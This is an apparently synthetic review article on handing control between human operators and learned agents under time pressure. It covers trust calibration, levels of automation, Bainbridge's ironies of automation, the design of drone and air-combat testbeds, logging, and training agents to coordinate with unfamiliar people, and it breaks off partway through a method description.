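# Trust and handover of control between human operators and learned agents under time pressure

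## Why handing control between people and learned agents is hard

A learned agent is a program that learned how to act through training, whereas older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers study how people work with such agents in aviation, driving and power-grid control rooms, often with only seconds or minutes between a mistake and its consequences. The operator is the person who supervises the agents, works with them or can replace them, and a handover is any transfer of control between operator and agent, in either direction. The central questions are when to transfer control and whether the person who receives it can do anything useful in the time left.

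The defence of an airport against a hostile drone is a good example. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator in which one operator and five learned drones guard a restricted zone. The intruder starts about 1,000 metres away and flies at up to 10 metres per second, so a direct run takes it roughly 100 seconds. A defending drone must come within 10 metres to neutralise it. The radar looks once a second and misses the intruder 5 percent of the time, and in one missed second the intruder can cover those 10 metres. The operator watches a map, selects a drone with one click and sends it somewhere with another. The human command outranks the agent's. (The interface also has a pause button, which a real airport would not.)

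A takeover is a handover in which the operator gains control, and an override is a takeover that the operator starts without a request from the agent. When an agent calls for help, the time budget is the time between the call and the moment when action comes too late, and the takeover time is how long the operator needs to make a first effective move. In an override, the agent makes no call, so the drone operator has to notice that something is going wrong, work out which of five drones to redirect, and find it a better course.

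In the harder of two scenarios, people who steered all five drones themselves won 64 percent of the time, while drones that had learned alone won about 80 percent. Drones that also learned from human corrections did about 10 percent better than those that learned alone. The eleven people who completed the workload part of the study rated correcting trained drones as less demanding than steering all five on every scale except physical effort. But all of them steered first and corrected second, so practice may explain some of the difference. The ratings also don't measure how fast or how well a person steps in when a drone is about to fail.

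### How the agents come to act as they do

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The policy of an airport drone takes in twelve numbers: the distances to the intruder and to the centre of the restricted zone, along two axes, at three successive moments. It outputs a turn in one of two directions. The drones learned which way to turn through reinforcement learning, rather than from rules written by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The team of drones received +1 when any drone neutralised the intruder and −1 when the intruder got through, plus a bonus at each step for closing the distance.

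Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in an environment they share. The standard model is a Markov game. At each step there is a shared state, every agent takes one action, and the state and actions together fix the odds of the next state and the reward each agent gets:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n), \qquad r_t^i = R^i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t^i$ is the action of agent $i$, $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and $r_t^i$ is the reward to agent $i$. With a single agent, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. With several, the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do, so each agent learns a policy that suits the partners it trained with. When a human operator overrides agent $i$, the operator's choice replaces $a_t^i$, but the other agents still follow policies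 fitted to a partner that would have acted differently.

The same arrangement appears in faster settings, such as air combat. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) connected AI fighter pilots trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning to a widely used military simulator, where people can engage with them in real time.

### Trust, and what people do with it

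Whether an operator steps in depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of leaving the agent in control or accepting its proposal. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can keep reliance from matching trust. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or may distrust it but leave it running because other tasks need attention. A log of who held control therefore records reliance and is a poor guide to trust under time pressure, which is one reason researchers also use rating scales.

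Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the agent performs in the situation at hand. Over-trust is trusting the agent more than its ability warrants, and under-trust is trusting it less. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted a faulty navigation system and let it carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-trusted automated controllers, so they rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

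Besides matching the system's average ability, trust should rise and fall with real differences in that ability, which Lee and See call resolution. It should also apply to the particular part of the system that earned it, which they call specificity. The airport drones that learned alone won about 90 percent of episodes when the intruder followed three fixed waypoints, and about 80 percent when its route included a random waypoint. An operator who trusts the drones equally in both situations has poor resolution. If the operator stops trusting all five drones because one missed, that is poor specificity, which seems an easy mistake to make with several agents on the screen.

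### Approving actions and overriding them

An operator with well-calibrated trust still needs a chance to act on it. That chance is usually described with a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. Afterwards, it always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and reports only what it selects at level 9, while at level 10 it ignores the person.

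Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator is slow to respond. Level 5 requires approval, often called management by consent, so the action waits until the operator answers. Level 6 gives the operator a veto, or management by exception, so the action goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. Supervision with a right to override demands even more of the operator, because the agents act continuously and don't submit each decision for review. If five drones each choose a turn at every step, for example, nobody has time to approve every turn.

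Cummings and Mitchell compared several of these levels under time pressure in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people each supervised four simulated attack drones with strict deadlines. The drones followed written rules and flew themselves in every condition. Only the help with scheduling and firing varied, at roughly levels 1, 2, 4 and 6, with three people at each. One system can therefore be at different levels for different tasks. At level 6, the drones armed and fired on their own, and a box on the screen gave the operator up to 30 seconds beforehand to stop them.

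The level-4 group did worst in the busy sessions. Their display highlighted future bottlenecks and suggested changes, and they responded by repeatedly asking to postpone deadlines, which added to their work. Cummings and Mitchell consider this version the closest to management by consent, and they contrast it with earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which consent had clear advantages over manual control. Groups of three are too small to rank the levels reliably, but the result suggests that a small change to the display can matter as much as the level of automation.

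### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the best-known case against leaving the operator as a backup. It starts with a designer who regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including abnormal situations, which are rare and hard to handle.

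Meanwhile, the operator gets no practice. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after months of watching a screen. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so they require above-average skill, but the operator is likely to be less skilled than average. Bainbridge also worried that although the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, the next generation would not have those skills.

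Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

Operators also need time to understand the state of a process before they act. Manual operators in process plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to see what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information. This is perhaps the most troubling part of the paper when compared with the 100 seconds of the airport case. Bainbridge's advice depends on the speed of the failure. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it fails within a few seconds,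 the response must be automatic, and where no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they need little thought.

Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who only monitors loses situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. If the automation then fails, that operator performs worse than someone who had been doing the task by hand. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation as a remedy, because they keep the person involved. The loss varies, though. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the people with the veto box had the least to do and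 showed, by a narrow statistical margin, the best understanding of current events. But they were no better than anyone else at predicting what came next, which operators need to do when they take over.

### What learned agents and short deadlines add

Bainbridge was writing about machines whose rules people had specified. She thought that even with these machines, no operator could check in real time whether the computer was following its rules. She wanted computers to use methods, and work at a pace, that a person can follow if that person must monitor their decisions in detail. A trained neural network has no written rules for the operator to compare with its behaviour. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that the old warnings all still apply and that AI adds new ones, including that its limits are opaque.

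Learned agents may also do the job in ways that people would not. When Islam and colleagues plotted 500 winning episodes flown by trained drones and 500 flown by people, the two sets of paths overlapped little. An operator who expects a drone to intercept as a person would may mistake a sound manoeuvre for an error, or miss a real error because all the manoeuvres look odd. Coordination is also difficult because none of the five airport drones can observe the others. When the operator pulls one away, the rest cannot detect the gap.

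Failures outside the training conditions are even harder to plan for. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), in a policy statement on guardrails for AI, notes that AI performs worse in situations unlike those it was trained on, and that people are expected to compensate even though these weaknesses tend to be hidden from them. A second intruder would be enough to take the airport drones outside their training conditions, because the policy's twelve inputs have room for only one. The policy could not represent both intruders, and nothing in its output would show the difference. Islam and colleagues give the more everyday example of a police patrol at night, which an automated system mistakes for an attack but a human operator would recognise.

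Time pressure makes all of this worse, because people cut back on checking first. Automation bias is the tendency to favour what an automated system proposes and to neglect evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, when a person accepts a wrong proposal, and errors of omission, when the system misses something and so does the person. In the study by Cummings and Mitchell, commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message. Operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions, although the busy sessions also offered somewhat more chances to make the error. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias in the group with the veto box, who let more wrong shots through than the two middle groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with the least help, who worked from a plain text table of the schedule,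 also made more such errors than the middle groups, and misplaced trust in automation can hardly explain theirs.

Overloaded operators fell back on simple strategies. Some attended to two drones and ignored the others for a while, which worked better than trying to watch all four. One operator who tried to watch all four left a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed. This fits Bainbridge's view that people in a hurry rely on what they have already practised well, which helps only if the practice covered the failure they face.

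Most of the experimental evidence on learned agents in this field concerns reinforcement learning and builds on decades of research on rule-based automation. Many of the newer methods have been tested only with simulated operators, not people. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sort 53 experimental papers into five types of team and question whether findings transfer between them. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at a building entrance; in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. The same questions now arise in office work with agents built on language models. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to a person who monitors such agents and may step in, and Reinbold (2025), in *Ironies of Agentic AI*, expects people to be called on for help in the situations they are least prepared for. Both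 are essays, so their claims rest on argument rather than on measurements like those in the drone studies.

Anyone who builds or judges a team of people and learned agents first needs a simulator that both can share, and then agents that can work with unfamiliar people. The next step is to measure trust and takeover time, and use the results to set rules for passing control and calling the operator. The last step is to compare simulated operators with real people, and behaviour in the simulator with behaviour on the job.

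## Building a simulator and a study in which people and agents share the work

A simulator for this research has to suit both the agents that learn in it and the people who join them later. Agents learn from thousands of runs, which should go as fast as the computer allows. People need a picture that moves at a natural pace and controls that respond at once. The airport drones took about 3,500 episodes to reach a 90 percent success rate in the easier of their two scenarios. At about 100 seconds per episode, the time a direct run takes, that would be four days of continuous play. That study's software runs on a platform called Cogment, which *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs* (El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. It can run episodes with an operator connected through a web page, or large batches with no display.

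### The task

Handovers matter only in tasks where the person and the agents need each other. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, also ask for a time limit, nested subtasks and interdependent pieces of work. They want the person to be responsible for the goal and work out the plan, not just assign jobs or rescue agents that get stuck. They rated 17 simulation set-ups from earlier research. Ten had a time limit, nested subtasks and interdependent work, but only one tried to isolate the time a person spends on a single agent, and only three seemed to be available for others to use.

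Their own testbed is a computer version of an escape room. The player sends simulated robots around a map to find coloured keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. Staying with one robot throughout is too slow, so the player has to leave each robot to work alone while directing the others. The robots follow simple scripted routines, so an experimenter can control how long each one works unattended by changing its speed. But anyone who wants to study learned agents would have to add them first.

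People depend on each other much more in the search-and-rescue studies of ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes the third study, which is set in the video game Minecraft. Three people search a collapsed building and bring victims to safety. The medic stabilises victims, the engineer clears rubble and knows which rooms may collapse, and the transporter moves victims fastest and can detect them from the doorway. Critically injured victims are worth 50 points and others 10, but the medic needs a teammate's help to wake a critically injured victim. Each team played two 17-minute missions with one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser.

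In *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, Huang, Freeman and colleagues describe AI advisers that were meant to judge how a team was doing and to give or withhold advice accordingly. The advisers only sent messages and never moved a character, so control never passed between a person and an agent, and the study provides limited evidence about handover. Asiala and colleagues think researchers could give an agent one of the three roles, and a person might then have to take over from it.

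### Physical realism

Asiala and colleagues distinguish physical fidelity, which is how closely a simulator copies the real environment, from cognitive fidelity, which is whether it demands the same kind of thinking. The cooking game Overcooked looks nothing like a military operation, but a game like it can still make players divide their attention under time pressure. They consider this good enough for exploratory research, but research on a particular application needs more physical detail.

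The airport simulator is two-dimensional and simplifies flight, but its sensors miss things about as often as defence experts said real ones would. That seems a sensible compromise, since the operator only decides where to send a drone and doesn't fly it. The air-combat system that Selmonaj and Schneider describe also needs realistic flight, because a fighter pilot flies the aircraft. They provide this by using one simulator to train the agents and another for people to use.

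Training takes place in a three-dimensional environment that they built around JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, with a model of the F-16. The flight model recalculates the aircraft's motion 100 times a second. People use VR-Forces, a military simulator that defence organisations already have but that doesn't support this kind of training. Once trained, the agents join it through Distributed Interactive Simulation, a standard network protocol that lets separate simulators share one virtual world:

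1. VR-Forces sends out packets that give the location, orientation and velocity of each aircraft.
2. A receiving program picks out the relevant packets and passes the new state to the agents.
3. Each agent's policy chooses an action.
4. The program sends a message back to VR-Forces, where people see the result.

The message in the last step can take two forms. It can give the new position of the agent's aircraft as calculated by JSBSim, so that the agent keeps flying the aircraft it trained on. Or it can contain only the agent's action, leaving VR-Forces to calculate the motion. Every aircraft then follows the same physics, but the agent's aircraft may handle differently than it did in training.

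People join with hand controllers or from a purpose-built cockpit with a joystick, and several can fly at once, with the agents or against them. The paper reports no user study and no measurement of trust. Its one performance figure, an 80 percent win rate with ten aircraft on each side, comes from agents fighting other agents. The paper leaves feedback from real pilots to future work, so for now the system is evidence only that the connection can be built.

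Selmonaj and Schneider are also developing a way to train agents inside VR-Forces itself, with several copies running at about 10 steps a second. The agents would learn in the same simulator that people use but gather experience slowly.

### Update rate and delay

The rate of 100 updates a second applies only to the flight model. The agent may choose actions less often, and the network and screen may each update at a different rate. Selmonaj and Schneider don't report these rates or the delay between them. Their connection uses UDP, which keeps delay low but doesn't check whether packets arrive. A lost packet could therefore make an operator look slow when there was nothing new to see.

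Operators lose time to delay twice, once before they see the problem and again before their command reaches the agent. If the two delays add up to half a second, an intruder flying at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres, which is half the range at which a defending drone can neutralise it. In a power-grid control room, where operators may have minutes, the same half second would hardly matter.

People who guide an agent also add a delay, because their feedback always comes slightly after the behaviour it refers to. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) is a platform on which people guide agents while the agents are still learning. In the main experiment, 50 people watched an agent play simple games and rated its behaviour as good or bad, while a neural network learned to predict the ratings. To allow for the delay, the algorithm assigns each rating to a window of recent steps. In a simplified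 bowling game, the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests trained agents that beat standard reinforcement learning by about 10 points in the same training time. In a faster game of hide-and-seek, human guidance gave no clear advantage. People with quicker reflexes trained better agents in that game, but this was one of many correlations that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Taking control and giving it back

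In the Cogment drone study, each drone has a ranked list of controllers, with the operator above the learned policy. When the operator sets a waypoint, a simple path-following program steers the drone there. The program removes each waypoint once the drone reaches it, and control returns to the learned policy when none are left.

Control returns to the policy automatically when a drone reaches the place the operator chose, so one person can redirect five drones with a few clicks and never have to remember to hand one back. But the operator may be busy with another drone when that happens, and the policy may have to resume from somewhere it seldom went in training. Islam and colleagues found that winning episodes with human corrections passed through 4,116 more distinct positions than winning episodes that the drones flew alone.

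The variety was useful for training. In the harder scenario, drones that learned with 500 corrected episodes passed an 80 percent success rate within 1,000 episodes of training, while drones that learned alone needed 5,000 or more. Adding 500 episodes steered entirely by people also helped, but no more than adding 500 from an already trained agent. Islam and colleagues' baseline, a set of written rules, won 53 percent of the time. All the success rates for learned drones come from test episodes in which nobody stepped in. The study therefore shows that training on handovers helps, but it gives no success rate for an operator and drones working together live.

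CREW offers a more direct handover, with a button that lets the person take control and steer the agent. Its experiment with 50 people used ratings, though, so it didn't test the button. In the air-combat system, people fly their own aircraft, and the paper describes no way to take over one that an agent is flying. A researcher studying takeovers there would have to add something like Cogment's ranked list.

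The escape room restricts what the player can see. In its first version, the player has to open a robot's view to direct that robot, and the overall map shows only the player's own estimate of where each robot should be. This gives a clean measure of how long the player attends to each robot, but it also removes the quick glance across the whole map that a real operator would use to spot trouble.

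### What to log

The escape room records how long the player deals with each robot, how long each robot then works alone, and how many robots are active each second. If each robot works alone for 40 seconds after 10 seconds of attention, one person can keep about five robots busy. Players often interrupt a robot before it has finished, so the second version of the testbed adds the time the robot would still have needed to complete its planned path. This added time is only an estimate when other traffic gets in the way.

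In the ASIST testbed, every component publishes its data to a shared message channel, and small programs turn the messages into measures, such as the time from finding a victim to rescuing them. The raw data grow quickly, and *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 2* comprises about 2,100 files and 300 gigabytes. They are still worth keeping, because a measure can mean something other than what its designer intended. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, point out that a long delay before rescue may reflect good planning, because some teams probably gathered the victims in one place and moved them all near the end. Researchers need the raw events to tell whether a particular team did this.

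The study could also record body signals. CREW can record eye movements, pupil size, brain activity and heartbeat in sync with the game, and *The ToMCAT Dataset* holds similar recordings from 40 three-person teams in a Minecraft rescue task. Eye tracking would be useful for showing when an operator first looked at a failing agent. The case for the other signals is weaker so far. Zhang and colleagues report no findings from any of the body signals, and the sensors take time to fit and make it harder to run many people at once.

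For a study of handover, the log should at least make it possible to work out who controlled each agent at every moment, and why that changed. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose to describe each episode $t$ as a trace with three parts:

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \langle s_t, o_t, r_t \rangle$$

Here $s_t$ is the scope of what the person hands over, $o_t$ is the checking the person does afterwards, and $r_t$ is how the person recovers control and what follows. They want researchers to read the three parts together, because someone who hands over a lot and steps in promptly may be a better supervisor than someone who hands over little and never checks. The record should also include time pressure, the person's view of the AI's competence and the stakes, since these conditions shape the trace.

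Nobody has yet implemented or validated the framework. Chiatti and colleagues had in mind people who use AI to answer questions about videos, where a person can hand over part of an answer and check it later. Adapted to agents that act continuously, a minimal log might look like this:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Run starts | Version of each agent, random seed, experimental condition and its place in the order |
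| Trouble begins | Which agent, what kind of fault, whether the experimenter planted it |
| Agent calls for help | When the agent sent the call and when it appeared on screen |
| Operator checks an agent | Which agent, and how (a click, an opened view, a glance) |
| Operator gives a command | What it was, when the operator entered it and when it took effect |
| Control changes | Which agent, who had control, who has it now, and the trigger |
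| Situation improves or fails | When the agent got back on course, or when the damage occurred |
| Clock changes | Any pause, restart or change of speed |

Every log entry needs a timestamp from one shared clock. Researchers can then use the changes of control to measure scope, the checks to measure oversight, and the later entries to measure recovery.

Suppose a drone turns the wrong way at second 40. The operator clicks on it at second 52 and sets a waypoint at second 55, and the drone starts to close in on the intruder at second 57. The override took effect 17 seconds after the wrong turn, and 12 of those seconds passed before the operator selected the drone, so an alarm might have saved much more time than a faster interface. If the simulator can restart from a saved state, the researcher can also replay the episode and set the same waypoint progressively later. If the waypoint no longer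 works when set after second 60, the operator had five seconds to spare.

### Making agents fail

If a team of drones loses about one episode in five, an operator will see six to eight failures in 30 to 40 episodes. These failures are genuine, but each happens at a different moment and in a different form, so the takeover times are hard to compare. Experimenters can instead plant a failure at the same moment for every operator.

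The ASIST rescue missions had two planted disruptions: a further collapse that blocked the way with rubble, and a loss of signal to the players' maps. Both changed the surroundings but left the advisers working as before. Chiatti and colleagues planted errors in the AI. In their study of 56 engineering students, 13 saw some deliberately wrong answers and were less willing to hand the next task to the AI. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

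With learned agents, the most convincing planted failure may be one that the policy produces by itself. The set-up screen of the airport simulator lets the experimenter choose the number of intruders and their routes. Adding a second intruder, which the drones' policy cannot represent, would probably cause a failure that looks like ordinary flying. If the experimenter froze a drone instead, the operator would notice at once, and the measured takeover times would be too short. The study also needs episodes in which nothing fails, to count unnecessary overrides.

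Choosing how often to plant failures is harder. If failures come every few minutes, people expect them and stay alert, which isn't the situation Bainbridge was worried about, but hourly failures give only one measurement per participant per hour. Existing testbeds mostly use short sessions. An ASIST rescue mission lasts 17 minutes and a round of hide-and-seek in CREW lasts 15 seconds, so neither is long enough to show how half an hour of uneventful watching affects an operator.

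### Practice, order and participants

Islam and colleagues taught participants the task with videos and then started collecting data. Participants won 62 percent of episodes in the easier scenario and later 64 percent in the harder one, which Islam and colleagues take as a sign that the participants were still improving. El Moujtahid and colleagues planned to add a practice period for this reason.

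A short practice session may not be enough. ASIST teams had hands-on training before their two rescue missions and still changed between them. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, sorted 222 of these missions into eight groups by the words that team members used, and seven of the groups contained mostly first missions or mostly second missions. Because of such learning, Bendell and colleagues analysed only each team's final mission, giving up half of their data. Letting people practise until their scores level off would be less wasteful.

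The effects of practice can also get mixed up with the effects of whatever the study compares. The drone study was open to this problem because its rounds came in a fixed order. Having half of the participants correct first and steer second would have avoided it. The questionnaire made things worse by asking people to compare each round with the previous one, which they couldn't do for the first round. People's behavior can change over a session even when the conditions stay the same. In the study by Chiatti and colleagues, students judged seven AI answers in a row, and with each one the odds that they would hand over more of a similar task rose by about 22 percent. Their trust ratings didn't show a matching rise.

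Of the 30 people who agreed to take part in the drone study, 11 finished. Most were familiar with video games, but few had experience with drones or defence. Students are easy to recruit and learn an interface quickly, but they lack the practised responses that an experienced operator would rely on under time pressure. CREW makes larger samples easier to collect by running many sessions in parallel, and Zhang and colleagues tested their 50 participants within a week.

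The number of runs can make a study look larger than it is. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork (2025)* analyses 1,095 missions from a later ASIST study, in which teams of three disposed of bombs. Only 276 people took part, and one of them played 131 missions. The analysis has to allow for the similarity between runs by the same person. In the rescue study, each team counts as one observation, and the 111 teams were spread over eight advice conditions, with about 14 in each.

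With groups that small, chance can put the better teams in one condition. Teams without an adviser seemed to move from the worst style of communication to the best faster than teams with one. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to an uneven allocation of teams, since 16 of the 28 missions without an adviser fell into the three best groups, against 9 of 28 for one of the AI advisers. They may be right, but they judged the teams by what people said during the missions, when the advisers were already at work, so the advice could also have caused the difference. A short test before the missions would have settled this, and the researchers could have used the results to balance the conditions.

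### Stopping the clock

Researchers often measure how well operators understand a situation by freezing the simulation, blanking the screen and asking them questions. In a task with a deadline, this changes what the study measures. A 30-second pause during a 100-second intrusion gives the operator 30% more time to think. The questions also give clues about what matters, so an operator who was just asked where the intruder is may look for it sooner when the picture returns.

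The two ASIST studies show how much a clock rule can matter. According to Jalal-Kamali and colleagues, the rescue teams had to spend the first two minutes of each 17-minute mission planning. In the bomb-disposal study, the clock stopped whenever a team went to the shop to buy tools, so players could plan for as long as they liked without losing any of their 10 minutes in the field. The designers wanted to see as much planning as possible, and they got it by removing the pressure to plan quickly. The drone operators could pause the simulation or run it at two or five times normal speed. Unless the log records each pause and change of speed, nobody can tell how long a person took to respond in real time.

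Chiatti and colleagues suggest asking about trust only at a few fixed points and relying on the log for the rest. Questions about the situation could also be asked only at fixed points. A researcher who needs answers during an intrusion can ask for them in separate episodes and exclude those episodes from the takeover times.

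## Training agents to work with people they have not met

Once a simulator is running, the agents need partners to learn with, and the easiest partner to provide is another copy of the same agent. This method, called self-play, needs no people and has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. In cooperative tasks, though, it often produces agents that do very well with their own copies and badly with anyone else. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected published results for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. One learned agent averaged 24 points with a copy of itself and 3 with partners it had not trained with.

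### A collision in a narrow kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns them a shared reward of 20 points. The kitchen called Coordination Ring has a narrow corridor around a central counter, with the onions at the bottom left and the pots at the top right. Two cooks can't stand in the same place, so they can't pass each other in the corridor.

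Carroll and colleagues saw many head-on collisions between people and agents trained by self-play. For any given part of the task, the agents usually worked with traffic in only one direction, while people had no fixed preference. Suppose an agent picks up an onion in the bottom left corner and sets off clockwise, up the left side. A person who has just filled a pot is coming back for another onion, along the top and down the left side, and the two meet head-on. This hardly ever happened to the agent in training, because a copy of itself would also have been going clockwise, so it keeps trying to step forward. Neither of them moves until the person backs up.

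Going clockwise is a convention. Another training run might settle on anticlockwise, which would work just as well, and a newcomer can't know which the agent uses. Some conventions are much harder to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

Let $V(\pi, p; k)$ be the expected score when an agent with policy $\pi$ works with partner $p$ in kitchen $k$. Self-play looks for

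$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi; k)$$

The same policy fills both places during training, so the agent gets no reward for working well with a different partner. Training this way does less harm in competitive games, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent would score 3 points against one, and scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, an agent that plans for a perfect partner would score 8 points with one, but scores only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

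### Training with a copy of a person

One remedy is to train with something that behaves more like a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They then trained a network to predict what a player would do in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. The clone $h$ takes the partner's place in training:

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, h; k)$$

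The clone was crude and sometimes walked into the other cook repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made it act at random after three steps in the same place. Agents trained with it still did far better than self-play agents when each was paired with a second clone, made from the other half of the recordings.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. Agents that had trained with the clone scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than with the second clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the clone could not do. In a kitchen called Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents always carried soup along the same path, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way.

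### Training with many different partners

Recording people takes time, and a single clone covers a limited range of habits. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced, uses no recordings at all. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. This gave a pool $P$ of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then learned to do well with the pool on average:

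$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\left[ V(\pi, p; k) \right]$$

The partners no longer learn at this stage, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. It did much better when some of its training partners were less skilled. Paired with a model trained to imitate human play, it and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the new agent had trained only with fully trained partners.

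Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a series of different agents. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored highest on average, and people preferred them to agents trained by every other method, including training with a cloned human. The comparison may be a little unfair to cloning, because the clone learned from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

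Later methods make the training partners more different from one another. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains each partner to do well with a copy of itself and poorly with the others. Among the agents that 25 people tried in Coordination Ring, only the CoMeDi agent beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, and by a narrow statistical margin.

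Training partners can differ in their habits and still share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent adds onions to the pot anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the same score, so it had never worked with anyone who had a preference of their own. Fictitious co-play also needs a new pool of partners for every new kitchen.

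### Training in many different kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to cope with any kitchen, because it would need more general conventions. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the idea. They wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens, all of them solvable. The agent still trains only with itself, but in kitchens that vary from game to game:

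$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{k \sim K}\left[ V(\pi, \pi; k) \right]$$

Here $K$ is the full range of kitchens. Getting out of a partner's way helps in almost all of them, but a rule such as "always go clockwise" is little use in a kitchen without a ring. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen, including those trained with fictitious co-play, scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues then tested their agents with 80 people in Coordination Ring and another difficult kitchen, Counter Circuit. The many-kitchen agents had never seen either one, but they outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. They scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random, which had also trained in the test kitchens. People nevertheless rated the many-kitchen agents as better partners than E3T and collided with them less. (The overall difference in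 ratings was statistically significant for a version with extra practice in the test kitchen.)

### CECP: many partners in many kitchens

Private conventions survive even this kind of training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents by self-play across many kitchens and then placed each one in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion. Some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play or CECP, turns this disagreement into training material, in two stages:

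1. Several agents learn separately by self-play, each across the full range of generated kitchens. Six of them, saved early, midway and late in training, form the pool of partners.
2. The partners stop learning, and a new agent trains with them, again across the full range of kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had already varied partners and kitchens together but got poor results with a standard network. When both change at once, the agent has a lot to work out from the score alone, so Zhang and colleagues also trained it to predict what will happen next.

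The agent's network has three parts. One part condenses everything the agent has observed so far in the game into a list of numbers, $z_t$. Another chooses the agent's action $a_t$ from those numbers. The third takes $z_t$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next state of the kitchen, $s_{t+1}$. The prediction loss is

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log P(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) \right]$$

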